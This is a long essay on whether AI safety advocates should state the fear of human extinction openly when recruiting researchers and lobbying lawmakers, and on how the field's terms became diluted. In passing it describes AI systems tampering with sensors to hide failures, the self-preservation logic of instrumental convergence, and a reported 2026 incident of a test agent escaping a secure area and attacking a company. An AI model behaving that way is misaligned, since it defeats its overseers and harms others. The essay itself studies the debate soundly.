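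The reticence was also short-lived. Nine months after the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used the term "x-risk" in the title of a paper for researchers, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, though they kept some distance from it by writing that "some say this is like playing with fire". A year later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discussed the dangers openly.

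The 2022 *AI Safety Arguments Competition* was open about extinction risk from the start, but its methods still drew suspicion. It offered $20,000, to be split among roughly 20 to 40 winners, for paragraphs or lines of up to 25 words that would persuade policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers. The organisers asked for explanations of "AI existential risk" by name and ruled out misleading arguments. Some entrants still preferred familiar comparisons. One likened AI to corporations, which are told to do what shareholders want and do it with unwelcome results. A critic complained that the organisers were rewarding arguments for being convincing rather than true, and paying for only one side.

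### Engineering language without a private fear

These recruiters all took the possibility of catastrophe seriously and had to decide how much to say about it. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) instead defend the engineering description of the field as accurate. They argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

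One literature review examined what safety researchers work on. The reviewers searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, up to 1 November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, plus 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. They read the remaining 383 and sorted them by the risk each one addressed.

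The largest of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight groups of papers dealt with problems of noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when images are corrupted or training labels are wrong. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers that discussed existential risk directly and the work on corrigibility, which concerns whether an AI system lets people correct it. They concluded that AI safety continues an older tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine.

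These proportions depend heavily on how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. "Robust" is a standard word for methods that tolerate noise, so searching for it was bound to turn up many papers about noise. They acknowledge that they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and probably missed important preprints, and people who fear extinction often publish in those places. Their review shows that a large body of safety research exists outside the existential framing, but it does not measure whether that framing drives anyone away.

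*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives some reason to doubt that talk of catastrophe drives most of them away. In the survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an advanced system reason to preserve itself. Those who hadn't might still decline to join a field defined by that argument.

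Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh discuss existential risk openly. They write that they do not mean to diminish its importance, and Kasirzadeh had already published a paper on two types of it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is more sceptical. It calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, yet it also argues that researchers can reduce existential risk by working on tangible, pressing problems, without making that risk a global priority. People can therefore prefer engineering language without being reticent, and a recruiter who uses it may simply be describing the job.

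Using the engineers' word "safety" as code for something else can also drive engineers away. Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who works on preventing extinction, said in an interview that people with his concerns had used "AI safety" as a euphemism since about 2015. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), whose author also wrote the 2018 essay, quotes him at length. Critch was not sure the euphemism had been a mistake, because before 2018 it had been hard to talk about bad outcomes at all. But by 2020 he often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars was "not really AI safety", which made little sense to anyone who took the term literally. The essayist admitted blurring the same distinction.

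### Whether the same work gets done

The strongest claim in this case is that scientists can do research that helps prevent human extinction without being motivated by that goal. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how 29 technical research directions might each help prevent extinction. They expected people to pursue many of these directions for unrelated reasons. They called it "a feature, not a bug" that so many relevant principles have present-day counterparts, because this allows people with different concerns to work together. But they warned that a technique that works on today's systems and fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

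The claim holds well for adversarial robustness. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a model misreads it. A company wants its content filter to withstand this kind of tampering. Hendrycks wanted models to withstand it for a different reason. If developers train a powerful system to score well on another model's measure of good behaviour, the system may search for behaviour that scores well without being good, much as an attacker searches for an image that fools a classifier. The measuring model has to be robust to that search. Either motive can lead a researcher to the same benchmark, and much work remained in 2022, when no model had human-level robustness even on a simple set of handwritten digits. The two motives could still lead to different research later, because Hendrycks and Woodside expected future threats to be broader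 than the attacks researchers usually studied, and someone concerned only with today's filters has less reason to study those other threats.

The case for recruiting through engineering problems fails for power-averseness, Hendrycks and Woodside's term for getting AI systems to avoid acquiring more power than a task requires. Someone who fears an AI takeover has an obvious reason to work on this. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside rated it as highly important and counted only "a handful of people" working on it. They conceded that it could make models less valuable commercially, and especially in war, and asked which military would want it. Because the restriction makes a product less capable, few engineers would come to the problem by trying to improve a product.

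Critch offered a general explanation of the difference in his interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He expected commercial pressure to solve the problem of aligning one system with one person, because a company cannot sell a powerful system that does not do what its user wants. He was less confident that such pressure would prevent harms that arise when many systems serve many people, because each party gains from its own actions while everybody shares the damage, as with pollution. The history of training from human feedback fits the first half of his prediction. In 2018 the essayist recommended the paper on learning from human preferences as an example of safety research, and by 2022 developers widely used the method to make language models more helpful.

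How much a recruiter can leave unsaid depends on the problem. A recruiter can hand someone a robustness benchmark without mentioning extinction, and the work will still make sense. But a recruit asked to work on power-averseness will ask why anyone would want a less capable product, and the honest answer is the fear of losing control. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves warned that researchers who aren't motivated by concern about extinction may drift towards goals that no longer bear on it. They wanted people who do have that concern to keep watch over the field, but critics who fear dilution consider this safeguard too weak.

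## The case for stating the fear of extinction openly

Defenders of candour would begin with loss of control, since a recruit who asks why anyone would want a less capable product ends up hearing about it anyway. They think most listeners can cope with being told plainly that AI may kill everyone, and that advocates have often mistaken their own embarrassment for the audience's resistance.

### What a speaker's embarrassment does

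In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners take social cues from the speaker. They dismiss the idea of extinction if the speaker seems ashamed to believe in it, but are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the danger as serious and widely recognised. On this view, many advocates have drawn the wrong lesson from their failures. Someone who raised extinction with an apologetic laugh, and got a laugh back, has not learned how people would have responded to a straightforward statement.

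Wildeford, in his argument about weirdness points, attributes the problem to the claim itself, while Soares attributes much of it to how the claim is delivered. Soares described no experiment that separates the two. The blue-slide experiments support him a little, because confederates who wavered lost almost all their influence.

Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a statement, not its tone. A speaker can be courageous while telling a senator that he needn't agree, offering to explain the reasons, and proposing to work together where their interests overlap. To pass Soares's test, the speaker must name the thing they fear and say how bad they think it is. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence but says only that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons fails, though someone whose main fear is bioweapons could say the same thing and pass.

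Soares's favourite example is a dinner in late 2024 at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The most they said was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about AI that improves itself, becomes superintelligent and wipes people out, and said this could start within three years. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in the comments that the story shows which beliefs are well received, not how people should voice them.

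### Four arguments against a safer subject

Soares gives four reasons not to campaign about job loss, chatbots that help bioterrorists, or data centres' water use instead of extinction, as some people would prefer. The reasons appear in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

He expects listeners to notice the evasion. When advocates press an issue they consider secondary, the reasons they consider it secondary also make their arguments seem slightly off. Listeners then decide that the advocate is confused or holding something back, and do not want either kind of person as an ally. This is a good objection to campaigning about water out of a fear of extinction. It is weaker against Hendrycks's robustness benchmarks, which are useful for other reasons too.

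Soares also thinks evasion is unnecessary. He has been talking to elected officials since mid-2023, and in his experience people respond far better to frank conversation about superintelligence than to attempts to redirect them to subjects such as deepfakes.

A third problem is that a campaign on a substitute issue may win the wrong remedy. Rules against deepfakes do not stop a company from building superintelligence. Substitute issues can rouse people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, largely over water, electricity prices and profits that go elsewhere. But a developer could answer the complaint about water by installing a better cooling system and carry on building.

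Finally, advocates who start with familiar harms and work up to superintelligence may need years, and Soares doubts they have that long. This argument depends on a forecast, though, and someone who expects superintelligence in thirty years would think there is time to go slowly.

### A direct pitch to recruits

While Soares was thinking mostly of politicians and the public, Neel Nanda wrote about recruits in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (February 2022), published soon after he joined Anthropic. Nanda complained that introductions to effective altruism spent too long on moral philosophy, particularly longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously because so many people may live in it. He thought two factual claims were enough to give anyone who believed them reason to act under most moral views: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe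 in their lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. He offered himself as an example, since he did not really identify as a longtermist and thought this made almost no difference to what he did.

In the discussion that followed, Nanda defended this with the same reasoning Wildeford had used for rationing. He argued that a recruiter can ask people to accept only a few weird ideas, and that if there is room for only one, it should be the probability of extinction rather than the moral worth of people who do not yet exist.

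One commenter doubted that the budget was fixed, because people who accept longtermism become more willing to think about extinction. They also pointed out that longtermism takes a few sentences to explain, while Nanda's shortest case for AI risk took more than a page. Another thought the pitch also needed to convince recruits that the proposed work would lower the risk. Many people in the field think that some safety research does not lower it and that careless work could raise it. A scientist deciding whether to change projects would probably ask about this early.

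Nanda eventually agreed that longtermism could stay in the curriculum, as long as it came after extinction risk and nobody presented it as a condition for caring about that risk. His evidence was his impression from running introductory fellowships that many participants found longtermism weird. He did not compare how many people each pitch recruited.

### What happened when people spoke plainly

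Soares's main evidence was the response to the book, including strong praise from five of seven national security professionals. One of the other two had no time. The other, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, commended the book's proposals but was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction. His endorsement shows that a reader can take a blunt book seriously without accepting its thesis. Soares acknowledged that cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama had brought few replies. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of the people they approached but lost track, so nobody can calculate an overall response rate.

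The campaign group ControlAI briefs legislators one at a time about superintelligence and extinction, then asks them to publicly support binding regulation. Policy experts had warned that these subjects were too far outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without losing standing. By February 2026, when Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, described its results, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and counted 112 as supporters. Alfour found persuasion the easiest step. It was harder to get lawmakers' attention and inform them, since most had never heard of superintelligence. A man who briefs officials in Europe later gave a similar account. He guessed that 2% of the policymakers he met knew enough to have an opinion, another 10% had heard mainly dismissals, and the rest had never discussed the subject.

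*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author) reports that by 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign signed. This rate is lower than 125 out of 160 because some lawmakers signed without a meeting. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are also likely to be more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counted 279 lawmakers briefed by March, and ControlAI has since put the figure above 300 across four countries.

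lgonza and the co-author belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and placed it at or near the top for speed. The climate campaign Zero Hour had gained about 45 parliamentarians a year. ControlAI gained roughly 94 a year, with about three staff working on British politicians. But none of the eight was a campaign about AI that kept quiet about extinction, so the comparison cannot show how much candour contributed. ControlAI's own history does not settle this either. By Alfour's account, the group first took up superintelligence with traditional methods and got unclear results, and it made noticeable progress only after it began the direct briefings. The briefings may deserve as much credit as the bluntness.

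The signatures also commit lawmakers to less than the briefings might suggest. According to the statement, Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, but the signatories themselves say only that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI. A critic of Alfour's post counted just 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories in February. He looked up five and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence, while the others had said nothing about AI or had talked about topics such as deepfakes and data centres. Alfour replied that he was showing that the experts' warnings about the Overton window had been wrong. He has good evidence for that narrower point, since many lawmakers heard about extinction and still signed.

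In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that American legislators had their own bill. But politicians had other reasons for alarm by then. In July OpenAI revealed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Ahmed (2026) described in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. Speaking openly about extinction may have helped the ban's supporters, but the July incident may have helped them too.

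### Two readings of a failed bill

Advocates also disagree about SB 1047, a California bill for which they softened their message and lost. In Soares's summary, the bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised friends who were helping to draft the bill to be much more explicit about extinction.

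One of those friends thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares thought the veto showed that the bill had been too mild to convey its backers' concern. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had attacked AI regulation as a threat to American competition with China and a help to established companies. Soares took this to mean that they saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. He thought a bill that asked for annual reports could hardly convince them that its backers feared for everyone's life.

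Soares conceded that each of them had found support for what they already believed, so the episode could not settle their disagreement. Shlegeris asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, and doubted that the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it would have. Soares said he had wanted a differently designed bill aimed directly at extinction. He recalled telling his friends that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory. If he remembered correctly, he and his friend were partly judging the bill by different standards, because his friend wanted a law and Soares also wanted lawmakers to understand the danger.

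The friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but that success in 2025 did not show that candour would have worked in 2023. Shlegeris thought the window had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that staffers had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates were responsible for much of the shift.

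Nearly all this evidence concerns politicians and public figures, not scientists. People who work in AI appear in it mainly as the group that declined to comment. Most of the lawmakers whom ControlAI briefs have never heard of superintelligence, while many machine learning researchers already have a view on it. Soares's advice to cite Nobel laureates and highly cited researchers may work on a listener who defers to experts, but a researcher is more likely to ask for the experts' argument. Alfour was not trying to recruit scientists. He thought technical safety jobs, including those in company safety teams, were diverting people from the more urgent task of telling the public and politicians about the risk of extinction.

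### When a contested claim sounds obvious

Soares wrote that speakers should treat the danger as obvious. Shlegeris agreed that they should not seem ashamed, but he thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience does not find it obvious. Listeners start to wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, has misjudged how many people agree, or is an ideologue. They also lose the natural opening to say that it isn't obvious to them and ask for the reasons.

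Shlegeris prefers to state his concerns plainly while saying which claims he expects people to find harder to accept. For example, he tells them that it is easier to accept that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take people's things. He once failed to do this in a talk. He had hoped the audience would push back, but somebody wrote a blog post criticising him for treating weird beliefs as obvious. This objection matters especially with scientists, who expect to question a claim before they accept it.

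Soares replied that he was not asking anyone to feign certainty or to condescend. He meant people who are sure that the race to superintelligence is reckless but sound doubtful in front of officials because they are thinking of arguments with friends over whether the risk is 25% or 90%. Shlegeris did not think this happened often. Another commenter, arguing from the 25% end, could not honestly say that the race "should stop" without saying how, because some ways of stopping it could make things worse. The commenter compared such a demand to that of the Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

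A different worry was that talk of extinction can sound like Pascal's mugging, an argument that people must act because even a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. People hear such arguments often and learn to ignore them. Soares agreed that they do damage, and he blamed the timidity of advocates who believe the danger is large but argue only that even a small chance would matter. Nanda's figure of 1% could easily come across this way, although he meant it as the threshold at which action becomes worthwhile, not as his own estimate.

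One reader noticed that in all the statements Soares approved of, the speaker says what "I" think, whereas in those he rejected, the speaker tells listeners what everyone can agree on or what they ought to worry about. A speaker may therefore be able to satisfy both Soares and Shlegeris by reporting a strong belief without assuming that the listener shares it.

### The quarrel of spring 2026

In spring 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, extended the charge of timidity to effective altruism as a whole. When someone on X asked him what bad things effective altruists had done about AI risk, he answered that they were too strategic about how they presented things and too slow to say what they thought.

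Bensinger attributed three attitudes to Amodei and a "cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" (those around the funder Open Philanthropy). By his account, they expected AI to become vastly superhuman soon, yet thought that good scientists should not speculate about dangers they could not already see. They assumed, until someone proved otherwise, that alignment was under control and that governments could not coordinate. They also wanted worried people to jointly play down their concerns, to avoid looking alarmist and to have influence when they needed it. Bensinger thought that society relies on people blurting out their views, and that it understands a danger less well when many of the specialists are visibly hiding what they think. He suspected that ordinary scientists in the same position would have been somewhat franker.

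The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, had publicly put the probability of doom at 50% and called the situation terrifying. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and said he wished there were five to ten more years before AGI. In Alexander's view, such people had stated their fears many times. They didn't believe that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, he argued, so they hadn't said so.

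Alexander then blamed MIRI's manner for driving people away. Readers often told him that his writing had made them take AI risk seriously after MIRI had put them off. He thought the problem was not MIRI's honesty but its poor framing and its failure to imagine how an audience would hear its message. He suggested that Amodei's writing sometimes seemed inconsistent because Amodei wanted to convey a serious danger while signalling that he was not one of "those MIRI people". Alexander also accused MIRI of helping to start the AI companies it feared and of sabotaging other safety advocates' strategies. His readers' testimony is some evidence, but people whom MIRI convinced at the first attempt had no reason to write to him.

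Shlegeris thought both men were confused about who believed what. He doubted that Bensinger had spent even 40 hours talking to the Open Philanthropy staff he was describing. Those who worked on AI had been thinking about the dangers of superintelligence for years, and Shlegeris had never felt any pressure from them to play down his own concerns. He thought the first two attitudes described Anthropic's leaders more fairly. But he believed Amodei was being honest, because Amodei really did put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%. (The 25% covered other ways for things to go badly.) Shlegeris thought the lower figure was indefensible.

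Shlegeris was almost as critical of Alexander. He wrote that some effective altruists did equivocate. He also argued that MIRI could not have alienated Amodei's main audience, which had never heard of it, and that many people found catastrophe within a few years implausible. He did not mind MIRI saying openly that the risk was high, but he thought it was mistaken about parts of the problem and therefore made unpersuasive arguments and bad recommendations.

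Bensinger apologised for sounding as if he were criticising everyone at Open Philanthropy, and called his wording confusing and sloppy. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, considered Bensinger's description something of a caricature, but still thought it fitted the leaders of Anthropic and probably those of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. He also accused Coefficient Giving of using its grants to punish people who would not communicate strategically. Shlegeris disputed that this was a fair summary of its record. Alexander's reply dismayed Habryka so much that he considered giving up his work.

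In a longer answer to Alexander, Bensinger changed the test from whether Anthropic's leaders had ever said anything frightening to whether their average statement, weighted by prominence, would inform someone who knew nothing about the subject. Amodei had given his 25% when an interviewer asked for it, and Anthropic did not put a warning on its front page. Amodei had also described long-term risks to lawmakers as "abstract and distant", although he expected very powerful AI within years. By this measure, a person can disclose a fear and still be reticent about it, as Hendrycks was in 2021.

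The measure works only if the critic knows what the speaker believes, and Bensinger has published a conversation in which he misjudged a speaker's beliefs. After reading a short review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book by the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, he concluded that MacAskill was not very worried. Shlegeris pointed him to a line in which MacAskill called the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI "enormously important", and guessed that MacAskill put the risk at about 5%. Shlegeris said that MIRI's staff often hear "probably fine" as "guaranteed to be fine". A listener cannot always tell whether someone who makes a mild statement is hiding a fear or is less afraid.

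## The case that quiet recruitment dilutes the field

Critics of quiet recruitment worry about dilution, meaning that AI safety may lose its original purpose if most of its researchers do not fear superintelligence. Even a speaker who hides nothing can recruit such people.

### How a field could lose its purpose

The argument is that quiet recruitment can dilute the field even if everyone acts in good faith. Someone who joined because robustness is interesting, and who has no particular fear of extinction, will sensibly pick a problem they can make progress on and publish. Research on controlling a system much cleverer than its makers may offer little progress and few publications. A few years later the same people supervise students, review papers and decide whom to hire, and they favour the kind of work they know how to judge, so "AI safety" gradually comes to mean that work. Donors who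 want to prevent extinction but cannot assess the research fund whatever carries the name, and their money brings in more people to do the same work.

Yudkowsky gave an early, bleak version of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that almost everyone in the field was there to tackle problems "on which they can appear to succeed", and that the field could not recognise real progress. He thought a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He also doubted that paying proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each would help much, because they had shown their ability where results are quick to check and probably would not know where the real difficulties of alignment lay.

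But he also found it hard to hope for real alignment work from anyone who had waited for somebody else to persuade them, even with a good argument. If he is right, a candid pitch recruits the wrong people too, and the choice between candour and reticence matters less than either side thinks.

The worry about money is older. Around 2017, in an online discussion among effective altruists, one writer proposed that advocates say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". The phrase would cover everything from a self-driving car crash to a paperclip maximiser, so sceptics could agree with worried people that accidents were worth preventing. A commenter replied that once there was money in AI safety, computer science departments would relabel their existing research to get it, as chemists had relabelled theirs "nanotech" in the 2000s. The proposer thought work on AGI had more to gain than to lose from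 sharing a popular label, because few people wanted to fund it under its own name.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a recruiter addresses 1,000 machine learning researchers. A candid pitch about extinction brings 20 into the field, and 15 of those work on the core danger, the loss of control over a superintelligence. A reticent pitch about reliability brings in 200, of whom 10 work on the core danger. The table shows what each pitch yields under different assumptions, with the output of one core researcher set at 1. All the numbers are invented.

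| Assumption | Candid pitch | Reticent pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Other recruits never convert, and their work is worth nothing | 15 | 10 |
| 10% of the other recruits later move to the core danger | 15.5 | 29 |
| Nobody converts, and each other recruit does a little harm (−0.05) | 14.75 | 0.5 |
| 10% convert, but donors fund only 100 people, chosen at random | 15.5 | 14.5 |

In the first row, the candid pitch yields more core researchers, 15 against 10, but a low conversion rate would erase that lead. The candid pitch leaves only 5 people outside the core work who might convert, while the reticent pitch leaves 190. If a share *c* of them converts, the two pitches are equal when 15 + 5*c* = 10 + 190*c*, which makes *c* about 2.7%. The same equation applies if nobody converts but each of the other recruits does work worth a fraction *c* of a core researcher's. On these numbers, the reticent pitch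 is therefore better if robustness research is even a twentieth as useful as core work. To reject it, a critic has to believe that hardly anyone converts and that the other work is either nearly useless or harmful.

The critic's case is stronger if donors cannot tell apart the kinds of research called "AI safety". If they will fund only 100 people under that name, they can support all 20 candid recruits but only half of the 200 recruited quietly, and so only half of the core researchers among them. The break-even rate then rises from 2.7% to about 11%. The assumption of a fixed budget is doubtful, however, since a field of 200 may attract more money than a field of 20. With enough money for everyone, the rate falls back to 2.7%.

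### Wentworth's streetlight

Neither pitch will do much good if core researchers give up. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compared most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. Wentworth, an alignment theorist, largely assumed this claim and linked to arguments for it elsewhere. He also apologised to the researchers whose thinking he was about to guess at.

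Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check for themselves. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing cases before a judge. He produces some small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob has made something, but they struggle to measure whether it helps humanity survive. Over time the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth conceded that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

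He thought the same thing happened to ideas inside AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI meets two safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other's views, read generously, might allow racing. The company adopts the second thinker's views and makes them even friendlier to racing.

Wentworth did not think selection explained everything, because he saw individual newcomers turn away from hard problems almost at once. His third character, Carol, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that they never learn anything has gone wrong. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by saying that her work will help with near-term AI, which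 will solve the harder problem for her. Wentworth thought that people like Carol most often don't ask whether the easier work brings them closer to aligning superintelligence, because their friends treat it as useful.

Wentworth blamed effective altruism's student clubs, which he believed were the main route into alignment. He thought they supplied fairly ordinary science and engineering students who lacked the mathematical tools to start making progress on the hard problems. He wanted people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, working in a community mostly separate from the existing field.

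This supports the dilution argument only in part. Wentworth faults the recruits' skills and incentives but does not accuse anyone of hiding the danger from them. Students who came through effective altruist clubs had probably already heard about extinction. The newcomers in his hypothetical all set out to work on alignment, and Alice, who understood her problem best, leaves it. If he is right, telling recruits the truth at the start will not keep them working on the core danger, and some of the 15 in the example will end up working alongside Bob.

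### Objections to the streetlight

Leo Gao, another researcher, accused Wentworth of a "nirvana fallacy" in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*. Gao sympathised with the complaint about most everyday alignment work, but not with the claim that the whole field had gone astray. He recalled that an older school of language researchers had insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language and made no progress on real understanding, a position that became increasingly hard to defend. In many fields, a few people do good work even though most of the work is bad.

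Wentworth agreed that 90% of anything is bad, but he complained that in alignment the bad work was also the most successful. Gao answered that AI research had advanced despite the same problem. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how models improve with size when it first appeared.

They turned out to agree about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Wentworth also thought that most of it was bad, but that it might reach the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. Another critic of streetlighting thought the alignment field of 2024 would solve the real problems through many easy projects, but only after a very long time. Someone who expects superintelligence in forty years can therefore accept much of Wentworth's description and still see no emergency.

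Readers who later reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* were divided. One wrote that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a correct preference for tractable problems. Even the most important problem may be a poor use of a career if nobody can make progress on it. The same reviewer said that Wentworth had got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of trainees at MATS, a programme that connects early-career researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and admission is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Those figures cast doubt on the picture of trainees as ordinary students from ordinary universities, although a selective programme can still select for the wrong skill.

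A second reviewer dismissed the post as "armchair psychologizing" about why opponents fail to agree. The flinching model is especially vulnerable to this criticism. Wentworth wrote that a researcher who loses one excuse will promptly find another, so nothing researchers say in defence of their work could count as evidence against his model.

A third liked the flinching model and the criticism of recruitment, but thought that people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without directly trying to solve the problem. If so, the first step of the dilution argument is wrong, because a recruit who is merely interested may produce what the field needs.

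People inside the field also disagree about how much of it is diluted. One participant in the discussion had met 100 to 200 AI safety people in about two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. Another believed that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the big problem, though they expected strangers' work to be worse. Both were judging by the people they happened to meet. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's literature review is more systematic, but it left out the safety forums and stopped in 2023, before much of the field's recent growth. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues described the field as "poorly defined and inconsistently measured", and thought this left researchers confused about how to contribute.

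### Who blurred the words

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, dates the broad use of "AI safety" to around 2015, as Critch does. He describes it as an effort to make work on existential risk legitimate by including ordinary engineering problems, and he thinks it partly succeeded. Some years later, people worried about extinction began to say "existential safety" to fight the dilution the broader term had caused. When Krueger joined the British government's AI safety institute as a research director, his fellow director Yarin Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

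Landau-Taylor (2025), a critic of the movement, blames outsiders instead in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. In his account, groups with smaller concerns took over the name "AI safety" to borrow the authority that people worried about extinction had gathered. The original users moved to "AI alignment" rather than fight over the name, and lost that name too. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which he hoped nobody could take over, but few of the people it was meant for adopted it.

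The two histories have different implications for recruiters. If Krueger is right that the advocates diluted their own label, they could have kept it narrow by being more candid. But if Landau-Taylor is right that their success made the label worth taking, candour might have made it even more valuable.

The later history of "alignment" fits neither account perfectly. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* traces the change in the word's use to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate words if a user arranged the prompt cleverly, but it did not follow instructions. Alignment techniques made it usable without such tricks. Problems that most AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to their work almost overnight, without any quiet recruitment, and many began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want. Krueger objects that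 this loose usage makes the situation look better than it is. He argues that when a company calls a model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to its developers, who have no convincing proof.

Replying to *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, Paul Christiano denied that "alignment" had ever had a pure meaning that could be lost. He traced the term to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "value alignment" and to a MIRI paper that called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", both of which are much broader than not killing everyone. He blamed the community for defining its terms badly, and singled out Yudkowsky's use of "alignment" for all research relevant to making advanced AI turn out well. He thought such a definition invites people to argue about what the word covers. He had some sympathy for "notkilleveryoneism" as a name for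 the narrower problem.

### Safetywashing

Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, modelled the term on "greenwashing", companies' practice of misleadingly presenting themselves as environmentally friendly. Calling something safetywashing therefore accuses people of more than using the word "safety" loosely. His example of greenwashing was Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in California, which, by his source's account, the oil company spent far more on advertising than on maintaining. For AI, he pointed to a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence", though he admitted that he had not spoken to anyone there. A commenter on his post remembered hearing the word often among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so it did not begin with people who fear extinction.

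Hendrycks, who had argued for recruiting engineers on a large scale, suggested a remedy in the comments. He and his colleagues had written a questionnaire for researchers to include in any paper they claimed would reduce existential risk. Another commenter feared that this would encourage safetywashing, because an author with a little ingenuity can describe how almost any AI paper might help. That commenter had spent about two years building a forecasting platform for AI questions before deciding that it didn't matter much for alignment.

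Hendrycks had wanted to use benchmarks to draw researchers in, but benchmarks raise a similar problem. He is also a co-author of Ren and colleagues' paper on whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety. If a score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can improve it without doing any safety research and report the result as a safety advance. Recruiting researchers through benchmarks therefore helps safety only to the extent that the benchmarks measure it.

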